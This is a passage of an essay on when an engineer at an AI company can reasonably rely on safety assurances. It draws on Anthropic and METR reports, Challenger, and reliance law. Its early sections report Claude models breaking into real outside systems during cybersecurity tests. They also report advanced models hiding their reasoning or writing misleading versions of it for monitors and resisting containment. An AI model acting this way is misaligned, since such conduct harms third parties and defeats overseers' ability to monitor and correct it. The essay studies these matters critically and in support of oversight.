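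The objection about authority is correct, because METR can criticise Anthropic but can't stop it. The objection about friendship is weaker than Gyges supposes, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't call its report far from adequate. METR's criticisms are therefore easier to trust than its agreement. Anyone who suspects that friendship made the reviewers generous can discount the verdict of "low" and still accept their criticism that it was weakly supported.

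Even a reviewer with no power can bring problems to light. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates this incident to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore didn't know about the break-in when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February. It has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

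On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards will follow in January.

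Under this timetable, each company will hire its own auditor before the standards are ready. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' terms as "police yourselves". President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board could assign the auditors or recheck a sample of their work, the scheme would be more like Gujarat's reformed one.

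Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but not that "the risk is low" until someone specifies what evidence would show that it isn't. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the raw evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators as well. She accepts that trade secrets will prevent full openness, and the redactions in November show how much can be withheld to protect them.

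The engineer has the advantage of being able to ask who picked the reviewer, whether the contract lets the company end the work early, and whether the reviewer asked for anything they didn't get. She may also be able to read the internal version of the report, which in this case described the monitoring less favorably than the public version did.

### Staff who doubt the strongest models

The July rating covers models that Anthropic had by mid-July. In November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that their companies' strongest models couldn't be released safely. They were probably thinking partly of newer models, so both they and the rating could be right.

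Mills's sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

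Both companies replied that safety could slow them down. Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had already delayed one model's early training to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed what the employees said about the models, and both described what they would do about it.

Readers can't check who the sources are, what they have seen or what they want. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small part of two large companies. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 2% held this view, there would still be 200 such people for a reporter to find. The sources may also have formed their opinions by talking to each other. The article is good evidence that some well-placed people have these fears, but much weaker evidence that most of their colleagues do. Unlike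 an ordinary reader, the engineer can ask the people who ran the containment tests whether the description is accurate.

Some insiders have spoken under their own names. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benton then joined METR, which gave it a reviewer who knows Anthropic well but also another tie to the company.

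Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, stayed at the company. He was one of two internal reviewers of its first risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Less than a year later, Mills reports, Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The two statements are consistent, because the rating concerned the models of summer 2025 and the warning concerned the pace since then. But an engineer who knew only the rating would have a very incomplete idea of what the company's safety staff thought.

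The assurances of leaders and safety staff differ most clearly when they concern the future. A safety researcher can tell the engineer what the tests found and whether she would release the model today, but only an executive can promise the engineer that the company will stop if the next test goes badly. Knowing which earlier promises the company kept would help the researcher judge that promise, but her skill in testing models would not.

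### Promises as a track record

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said the change gives the company flexibility it needs, and he argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

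This is a serious argument, and it may be right about what Anthropic should do. But the change also altered what employees can infer when training continues. Under the old policy, if Anthropic continued, either it thought it had met its own standard or it was breaking its word. If it would always have continued when it had met the standard, and 20% of the time when it hadn't, an engineer who started at even odds should have been about 83% confident that the company had met its standard once she saw the work go on. If the new policy raised that 20% to 80%, she should be only about 56% confident. Some people had taken jobs at Anthropic or made other important decisions because of the old promise, and they now have less reason for confidence than they did then.

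Openly changing a promise is still better than quietly breaking it, since the people who relied on it can reconsider. One changed commitment is also only part of a company's record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. Calvin's grievances include the dropped commitment, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins during cybersecurity tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and in its September assessment it judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

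Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. In response, he listed choices that had lost the company money or political goodwill, such as using strict biological filters, supporting California's AI safety law, delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic made these sacrifices but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice. If so, they are weaker evidence of what it would do if safety were the only reason to act.

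The engineer should weigh each item by how directly it bears on her question, rather than count the items on each side. She wants to know whether Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier for safety, and the February change is the most direct evidence on that. Supporting a law and continuing to pay for biological filters are evidence that it will make some sacrifices for safety. Similarly, OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that it will accept a delay of about two weeks after a model escapes, but not what it would do if making a model safe took a year.

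*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, said the company gave outsiders few ways to hold it to account and had declined to share past security incidents. OpenAI's November account has a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them, so an employee can now compare the incidents she hears about at work with those OpenAI discloses.

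### Will companies ever make a strong safety case?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, doubts that companies will do much better than this in time. His *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) discusses safety cases that would show, in a form others could audit, that a company's powerful systems are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a model capable of serious sabotage, and researchers probably won't have worked it out if such models arrive within a few years. A company that insisted on a strong case would then have to stop or slow down drastically while its competitors continued, and Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to do that.

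Most of what has happened since supports him. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone for almost exactly the reason he predicted companies would keep going. OpenAI describes rigorous safety cases as a goal. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on how Anthropic built its 2025 report, the speaker says the team had worked on such cases for more than two years. It ended up defending a few dozen small claims, with a couple of pages of argument for each of nine ways things could go wrong. The report covered models much weaker than those of late 2026.

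The pauses count somewhat against Greenblatt, because they show that a company under heavy competitive pressure can stop frontier training. OpenAI's view that no frontier run should continue without structured documentation would count for more if the company had ever abandoned a run because the documentation was unconvincing.

His argument doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous. He predicts that companies will offer best guesses where people might have hoped for strong assurances. A company could prove him wrong by writing down in advance what would count as failure, letting an outside reviewer refuse approval, and then stopping until that reviewer was satisfied. A rule that bound every developer would make this much easier, since none would fall behind the others by waiting.

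A company can partly test its safety assessments without depending on competitors. One team could secretly train a model to have a hidden harmful goal, then give it to the people who write the safety case, mixed in with ordinary models. If they rated it safe, that would be some evidence that their other ratings are unreliable. The engineer can ask whether her company has tried this and how often the planted model was rated safe.

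## How high stakes raise the standard for relying

Suppose a colleague who is right 99% of the time tells an engineer that a server rack is disconnected from the power. His word is good enough if she only wants to relabel the cables. But if she is about to touch a bare high-voltage conductor in the rack, she should test it first, even though her evidence is the same, because a 1% chance of death is far too high.

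The safety team's assurance about the next model raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Even after the engineer has allowed for the team's interests and for possible flaws in its argument, she has only a probability of disaster, and she still has to decide whether that probability is low enough.

### A threshold for going ahead

Let B be the benefit of a project if all goes well, L the loss if it ends in disaster, and p the probability of disaster. On average, going ahead is worth

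(1 − p) × B − p × L,

which is greater than zero only if

p < B ÷ (B + L).

| Size of the loss compared with the benefit | Probability of disaster must be below |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% (1 in 1,001) |
| 10 million times as large | about 1 in 10 million |

If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, the safety team's estimate of 0.1% in the earlier example is almost exactly at the threshold. The 0.59% that the engineer reached after allowing for a flaw in the team's argument is about six times the threshold.

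Higher stakes also call for stronger assurances. An assurance from the disinterested reviewer described earlier could lower someone's probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%, which is enough if the loss is ten times the benefit. Getting below 0.1% would take assurances from three such reviewers working independently, or from eleven independent sources with a stake in the launch.

The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For AI that could threaten the whole species, he suggests a limit of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, and calls this a very crude upper bound. By the formula, that limit is right only if the loss is about ten million times the benefit. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases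 might think the loss is only 20 times the benefit, which gives a limit of 4.8%. Someone who counts every future generation among the victims could get a limit far below Price's.

The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. It would allow a 0.05% risk of killing everyone in a town for the sake of people elsewhere, as long as the benefit was more than about a two-thousandth of the loss. Many people think the residents have a right not to bear such a risk without their consent. On that view, a project that passes the test may still wrong them.

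The calculation also leaves out the harm done by delay. If the project is a treatment for a fatal disease, people die during the wait. When the loss is a thousand times the benefit, and delay would do as much harm as the project would do good, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. But if six more months of testing would remove the danger and sacrifice only 5% of the benefit, launching now gains little over waiting, and the threshold falls to 0.05 ÷ 1,001, or about one in 20,000.

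### The judgement inside the word "safe"

A safety team that calls a model safe has judged, at least implicitly, that its evidence is strong enough given how bad a mistake would be. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make the same kind of judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis, because evidence never completely proves one. For example, we should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

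Critics replied that scientists should only report probabilities and let other people decide what is low enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability, which requires the same judgement. But a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is stating how confident she is, and she can do that without first accepting a separate hypothesis about how confident to be.

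Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that scientists take such risks long before they have a result to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency and for the paper industry, and all three counts differ. The seven pathologists who worked on the paper industry's count in 1990 couldn't agree, so they voted.

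A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Treating them all as cancerous will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. The choice had practical effects, since Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 count, but it was largely hidden from regulators because they worked from the totals.

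AI safety teams face similar choices. Suppose a team reads 1,000 records of a model's behaviour and finds five clear attempts at sabotage and 30 cases that it can't classify. It could honestly report a rate of 0.5% or 3.5%, as long as it explained the figure. Price quotes Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms and criminal courts, which handle doubtful cases in opposite ways. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, so as not to miss anyone who is, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. The engineer should ask how her team counted its doubtful cases.

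### Is anyone an expert on acceptable risk?

To defer on whether a risk is acceptable, and not only on how likely it is, the engineer would need to find someone better placed than she is to judge acceptability.

Moral philosophers are practised at noticing what an argument leaves out, and economists can estimate parts of B and L. But careful philosophers disagree about how much future generations count, and nobody can score their past judgements the way they could score a forecaster's predictions. An elected government has a better claim to decide for everyone. That claim rests on its authority rather than on better knowledge, so its approval could make a project legitimate without showing that the gamble was good. The people at risk know best what they would accept, but most of them have had no say.

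So it seems she should not adopt anyone's verdict on whether the risk is acceptable without looking at the reasons. She is much less of a novice on this question than on deception in AI models. She can understand who would profit, who might die, whether those people agreed to the risk, and what would be lost by waiting. She should take advice on these points, and it may change her mind, but an executive who tells her only that the risk is "acceptable" gives her very little information for judging it.

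### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, the elastic seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Price presents the decision to launch as a lesson in how not to listen to a safety team, and the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes that decision almost hour by hour.

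Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time for the space shuttle Challenger. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had leaked past some of them. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F. When asked to quantify his concern, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, said he had no data to do it. George Hardy, a NASA official, said the advice appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it.

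Thiokol's managers conferred for about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching, although according to Boisjoly no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

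NASA's officials argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a rule about the temperature of its joints, and that soot had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. But Lund later testified that the burden of proof had switched that night. Normally Thiokol had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. This time its engineers found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't, even though they were right to worry. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out at the hearing that five of the seals had held.

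The threshold was very low because delay would have done little harm. Thiokol's people had at first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, and a few hours, or even a few days, mattered much less than seven lives and a shuttle. Boisjoly needed only good reason to think the probability was above the threshold, not an exact figure. As Price says of such cases, people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough estimates.

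Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, gives the case's famous risk estimates. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. These estimates were for shuttle flights in general, so they didn't allow for the cold that morning. The engineers also weren't all equally worried, since those who built the main engines put the risk from the engines at 1 in 10,000.

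Feynman complained that officials treated earlier successes as proof of safety, and compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. A short calculation supports him. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely should therefore have been only about 56% confident in the managers' estimate after 24 successes.

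A risk of 1 in 100 may be acceptable to a test pilot who knows the figure. But Challenger's crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, and Feynman thought the worst effect of management's claims was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Management's low figure also made it harder for other people to judge for themselves whether the risk was worth taking.

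### "Management has cleared it"

If a supervisor told a technician at the launch pad that morning that management had cleared the launch, the technician could reasonably have believed that the formal reviews were complete, which was true. He could also reasonably have believed that no serious objection remained. This was false, but he couldn't be blamed for believing it, because the launch director and three other senior officials didn't know about Thiokol's objections either, and the official paperwork didn't mention the O-rings.

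But he could not reasonably have inferred that the risk was 1 in 100,000. Suppose he first put the risk at 1 in 100 and expected management to clear 95% of safe launches and half of doomed ones. Learning that management had cleared this launch should have lowered his estimate only to about 1 in 190. To reach 1 in 100,000, he would have needed to believe that management stopped about 999 of every 1,000 doomed launches.

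Some people working at the pad also had information that the decision-makers lacked. A crew checking for ice measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster. The launch rules set no limit for surface temperature, so the crew wasn't concerned and didn't report it. That was understandable, because their job was to look for ice. But a clearance is weak evidence about conditions that the people who gave it didn't consider, and a reading so far below normal was a good reason to ask whether they had considered such cold.

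People can't apply a higher standard when more is at stake unless they know what is at stake. The Presidential Commission found that the technicians' written instructions didn't mark the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It also found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference call with Thiokol. Similarly, the engineer may not be able to tell from a work order for a failed rack whether the rack serves a chatbot or trains the model that worries her colleagues.

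If a technician had heard about the engineers' objections, "Management has cleared it" would have shown him only that the managers outranked the engineers. He should have asked whether the engineers had changed their minds, and if so, why. An employee whose leaders have signed off on a model can ask the same about the people who ran the tests.

### Do the stakes change what she may believe?

Philosophers generally agree that the stakes can affect what a person should do, but they disagree about whether the stakes can also affect what she is justified in believing.

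Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, imagine a traveller in Boston who hears from a stranger that a train stops at Foxboro. The stranger says that he learned this when he bought his ticket. If it hardly matters to the traveller, she can take his word for it. If her career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, she should check. They argue that in the urgent case she isn't even justified in believing him, meaning that her evidence isn't good enough for knowledge. The view that practical stakes can make this difference is called pragmatic encroachment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

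1. Suppose the traveller knows that the train stops at Foxboro.
2. She also knows that if it does, boarding without checking is the best thing she can do.
3. She therefore knows that boarding without checking is the best thing she can do.
4. So it is rational for her to board without checking.

When her career is at stake, it isn't rational to board without checking, so they conclude that she doesn't know the train stops there.

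In a later article, Fantl and McGrath describe a bet that today is Tuesday, in which you win a euro if you are right and the world ends if you are wrong. You would be foolish to take it, even on an ordinary Tuesday. The reasoning about the train therefore has a strange consequence: merely having the chance to bet would mean that you no longer knew what day it was.

*Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology* (Kim 2017) calls the opponents purists. They hold that only evidence and other things connected with the truth matter. One of their examples is a surgeon who has studied a patient's chart and knows that she should take out the left kidney, but sensibly checks again before she cuts. If she knows this, then knowledge doesn't always make it reasonable to act without checking. Timothy Williamson suggests that the urgent traveller may know that the train stops at Foxboro without being in a position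 to know that she knows. Kim also reports that experiments on how ordinary people talk about knowledge have been inconclusive.

Weatherson (2005) offers a compromise in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* He thinks that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as true when making the decisions one actually faces. A traveller who is 97% confident in what the stranger told her might treat it as true when little depends on the train, but not when her career depends on it. The stakes then affect whether she counts as believing the stranger, but her evidence supports 97% confidence in both cases.

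The traveller has only her own career to lose, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Fantl and McGrath measure the stakes by a person's own goals, so an engineer who cared nothing for strangers might be justified in believing an assurance on evidence too weak to justify the same belief in a more caring colleague. Philosophers who defend moral encroachment avoid this result by holding that possible harm to others can raise the standard of evidence whether or not the believer cares about that harm. A purist would say that the two engineers have the same evidence and should be equally confident, and that the callous one's mistake is in how she acts.

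Weatherson's approach is the safest for making decisions because it keeps the probability separate from the stakes. If the engineer raised her estimate of p because a catastrophe would be terrible, and then compared it with a threshold that already included L, she would count the stakes twice. None of these views allows her to act as if the model were safe when p is above the threshold, but they differ over how she could defend herself afterwards. A purist could accept that her belief in the assurance was justified and still criticise her for acting on it, while a defender of encroachment might deny that the belief was justified.

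### Pascal's mugging

If very small probabilities can matter, anyone could seemingly stop any project by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. You are almost certain that he is lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a number of lives large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. In the formula, the threshold approaches zero as L grows.

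Price accepts that this is a reasonable point but replies that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and the mugger has none. More importantly, he says, the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The surveys support him on this, since one panel's median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 was 5%. At 5%, the gamble is bad if the loss is more than 19 times the benefit, so the argument doesn't depend on imaginary stakes in the trillions.

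His second reply works better for AI as a whole than for a single model. If a safety team had excellent grounds for putting the risk from its next model at one in a trillion, anyone who still wanted to stop the model just because extinction would be so bad would be reasoning much like the mugger's victim. But so low a figure is hard to justify, because the argument for it could contain a mistake. An estimate of 0.1% is a billion times higher, and people insure their homes against fires that are about that unlikely.

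Price also sets his low bar for taking a risk seriously, which may mean investigating it rather than stopping work. He argues that people who want to set a catastrophic risk aside need to be far more certain than people who want to look into it, even if both are experts. He criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* for dismissing talk of AI doomsday without anything like that certainty. An executive who tells the engineer that worrying about the next model is just Pascal's mugging should be able to give her a probability and a good reason to think it is tiny.

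## What the law counts as reasonable reliance

Judges often decide whether someone who trusted an assurance acted reasonably, sometimes when experts disagree about the danger. They have developed tests for workers who trusted an employer, for company directors who trusted an adviser, and for doctors whose colleagues are divided. Nobody designed these tests for AI, so the engineer can use them as a guide only where her position is similar.

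### Workers whose employers said it was safe

Jennings Dodson hauled rock in an Arkansas coal mine. His loaded car weighed about 5,000 pounds and ran along a raised track on wooden props. The miners complained repeatedly to their boss, McDonald, that the track was dangerous. McDonald refused to repair it, threatened to replace anyone who wouldn't work, and, according to Dodson, said it "would stand a thousand years". The props gave way, and Dodson fell 12 to 15 feet among the rocks.

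In *Mama Coal Company v. Dodson* (1920), the company argued that Dodson had assumed the risk. Under that doctrine, a worker who knew and understood a danger couldn't recover compensation, even if his employer's negligence had created it. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $400. Dodson's fears about the track did not automatically defeat his claim, because the court held that a worker may to some extent rely on an employer's express assurance that a place is safe, unless the danger is so open and obvious that a person of ordinary prudence wouldn't go on.

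Ten years earlier, a Kentucky court had explained how an employer's assurance affects what a worker has to check for himself. Haley, a labourer, had a job that was safe only while a machine was stopped. His employer told him that the machine was stopped. The room was dark and noisy, Haley didn't check, and the machine tore off his arm at the elbow. The company argued that he should have taken ordinary care to find out for himself. Judge O'Rear (1910), in *Price & Lucas Cider & Vinegar Co. v. Haley*, answered that requiring this would make the assurance worthless. Haley might have had to investigate if nobody had assured him, but he could rely on his employer's "superior knowledge, judgment, and providence".

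Employers' lawyers wanted a stricter rule, under which a worker who thought a job dangerous could not rely on an assurance that it was safe. The Texas Supreme Court rejected a company's argument for this rule in *Beck v. Texas Co* (1912). Mike Beck was riding home from work on a hand-powered rail car with two mismatched, loose and badly worn wheels. He knew about the wheels and that there was some danger, but his foreman, Charlton, told the men that the car was all right and got on it himself. It derailed at eight miles an hour or more, and Charlton had known that anything above three was unsafe. A jury awarded Beck $4,000, an appeal court took the award away, and the Texas Supreme Court restored it. The judges quoted a legal writer who thought that the law should excuse a worker for deferring to his employer's superior judgement, because the worker has a duty to obey and the two are not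 in equal positions.

The company's lawyers lost the argument about compensation, but they had a point that Beck's own belief mattered. If he had still expected the car to derail after hearing Charlton, the assurance could hardly have justified him in thinking the ride was safe. He testified that he thought it was safe once Charlton had said so and the other men had got on. The engineer should likewise check whether she is still worried after hearing the safety team's reasons. If she is, she is relying on an assurance that she doesn't fully believe, and she needs some other reason to go on working.

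Charlton's behaviour is also a reason to be wary of trusting people because they share the danger. He was sitting in the car when it derailed, yet he explained the speed by saying, "I just got careless and didn't care." A safety researcher who would die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to be careful, but she could still be careless.

The argument from superior knowledge applies well to a safety team that has seen test results the engineer hasn't. The arguments from obedience and unequal power apply less well. They help explain why it would be unfair to hold Dodson's decision to stay against him, but they don't make McDonald's assurance any more likely to be true. An engineer with savings and other job offers can also refuse an order more easily than a miner whose boss has just threatened to replace him.

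The exception for obvious dangers offers little protection in AI work because the danger would almost never be obvious enough to defeat the assurance. A miner may be able to see that a prop is rotten, but a worker in a server room cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one by looking. A prudent person might accept a 1% chance of injury for a good wage, but a 1% chance of catastrophe would be far too high.

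The biggest difference is that Dodson, Haley and Beck risked their own bodies. The courts were deciding whether a negligent company had to compensate a man it had injured, and a rule generous to the worker made the company pay. If Dodson's car had crushed a passerby below, a court would have had to decide whether McDonald's assurance entitled him to endanger her. These decisions don't answer that question, which is much closer to the engineer's.

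Judges treated a promise to repair differently from an assurance of safety. In Kentucky, a worker who received a promise to repair could keep working, with extra care, but only for as long as the repairs should reasonably have taken. This distinction is useful in AI companies. If managers say in January that the monitoring software has gaps and that they will fix them by March, they have admitted that it doesn't yet work properly. By June, an engineer can no longer cite that promise as a reason to trust the software.

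### Directors who rely on experts

Company directors resemble the engineer more closely in one way, because they risk other people's money when they act on expert advice. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on information from officers and employees, or on outside experts. Directors must reasonably believe that an outside expert's advice is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) traces how the protection grew. Until 1987 it named only accountants and appraisers as outside experts, but it now also covers lawyers, bankers and other specialists.

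The leading case concerned Michael Ovitz, whom Disney hired as its president in 1995. He left about 14 months later with a severance package that shareholders valued at more than $140 million. Disney's directors had taken advice from Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay. Crystal later said nobody had added up what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz early, and he wished someone had.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Chief Justice Veasey held that Crystal's regret was not enough to defeat the directors' defence. The law presumes that directors relied on their expert properly, so shareholders who sue must allege specific facts to the contrary. Veasey gave six examples of what those facts might show, and an engineer could make a mistake similar to each of them.

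| What shareholders could show about the directors | A similar fault in the engineer's reliance |
|---|---|
| They did not in fact rely on the expert | She had decided to go ahead before she read the safety report |
| They did not rely in good faith | She ignored a colleague's proof that a key test was broken |
| They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence | She took a sales executive's word that the model had no hidden goals |
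| They were responsible for a careless choice of expert | She asked only the friend who was most likely to reassure her |
| They overlooked something so obvious and important that this was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised | She never asked whether anyone had tested the final version |
| Their decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud | She helped to conceal a failed test so that the launch could go ahead |

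The directors had the figures to work out the cost of dismissing Ovitz, but according to the complaint, neither Crystal nor anyone else did the calculation. Similarly, an AI company could publish ten careful reports, each rating one model's risk as low, without anyone working out the combined risk. An engineer could ask for that figure without understanding deception in AI models.

The shareholders later rewrote their complaint. According to FindLaw, they now alleged that Crystal had warned one director in writing before the hire that large signing bonuses are hazardous, because the company bears the full cost even if the executive leaves early. After 37 days of trial hearings, the judge found that every director had acted in good faith, as Cadwalader's *The Disney Decision* (2005) reported.

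Delaware directors don't have to repeat the expert's work. Rokas, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law*, contrasts this with Australia, where directors must make an independent inquiry. But he quotes an earlier Delaware decision that a board is entitled to "good faith, not blind reliance". Directors lose the defence if they consciously disregard their duties, learn from their own expertise or an employee's tip that the advice is wrong, or accept only favourable advice. They don't usually lose it just because they should have known better.

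Delaware law is this forgiving for a reason that doesn't apply to AI catastrophe. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning a company $100 million and a 40% chance of losing it $50 million. On average the company gains $40 million, so its shareholders should want it to go ahead. But a director who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain only $100,000 from success, and if courts punished every bad result, she could be liable for the full $50 million. She would sensibly vote no. Uebler quotes a Delaware judge who used this reasoning to argue that shareholders are better off if the law protects directors who take risks in good faith. An AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who never bought shares in the company, and they have no comparable reason to want its staff protected.

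### Directors who stand to gain

Delaware lawyers disagree about whether the defence in section 141(e) covers directors with a personal interest in the decision. The wording doesn't exclude them, but the Court of Chancery, which hears these cases first, has refused to let them use it as a complete defence. In a 1999 case, two directors who had gained from the sale of their company's assets for less than a fair price cited a lawyer's advice that the deal was fair, but the court held that the advice couldn't protect them. In 2007 it made a director, Adam Jerney, repay a $3 million bonus with interest, although consultants had advised on the bonus plan that he and his fellow directors approved for themselves. The judge feared that a complete defence would let hired experts take over the court's job of deciding what was fair.

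Uebler thinks the court is wrong. He argues that an honest director who chooses a qualified expert carefully shouldn't have to guarantee that the expert is right, even if she stands to gain from the deal. He would protect her only if the unfair part of the deal came from the expert's advice, and he says no director would profit unfairly under his approach.

He has a good point about blame, since an expert can mislead a shareholder as easily as anyone else. But a person with an interest may choose an agreeable expert and stop asking questions as soon as she hears what she wants, without realising she is doing either. The court's position allows for this, but still lets an interested director cite the advice as one sign that she behaved fairly. In the 1999 case, the judge said that advice from an independent lawyer for the company would have counted in the directors' favour.

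An engineer who holds shares in her company is an interested party too. She can reasonably give some weight to the safety team's assurance. But she should look harder for a reviewer the company didn't choose, and be suspicious if she finds herself checking only the bad news.

### When competent doctors disagree

Disney's directors had a single adviser on executive pay, but in English medical cases, experts have contradicted each other. In *Bolam* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors take the opposite view.

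*The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this test to a child's death in *Bolitho* (1997). Patrick Bolitho was two years old and in hospital with breathing difficulties. A senior doctor didn't come when nurses reported two serious episodes, and after a third, Patrick's heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died. A tube in his airway would have saved him, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving it out would have been acceptable practice. Five experts said any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, while three said Patrick's symptoms didn't call for it.

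The trial judge found it hard to see the logic of leaving the tube out, but he didn't think he could substitute his own view for the experts'. Patrick's mother lost. The House of Lords agreed with the result, but added that a court may reject an expert opinion that has no logical support, although this will very seldom be right. The court must be satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible", as quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*.

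*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that the trial judge wouldn't have been acting as an ignorant layman if he had sided with the five experts, because he would have been following the experts he found more convincing. Judges routinely choose between witnesses. But the House of Lords had a reasonable answer in this case, since inserting the tube meant anaesthetising a small child and carried its own risks.

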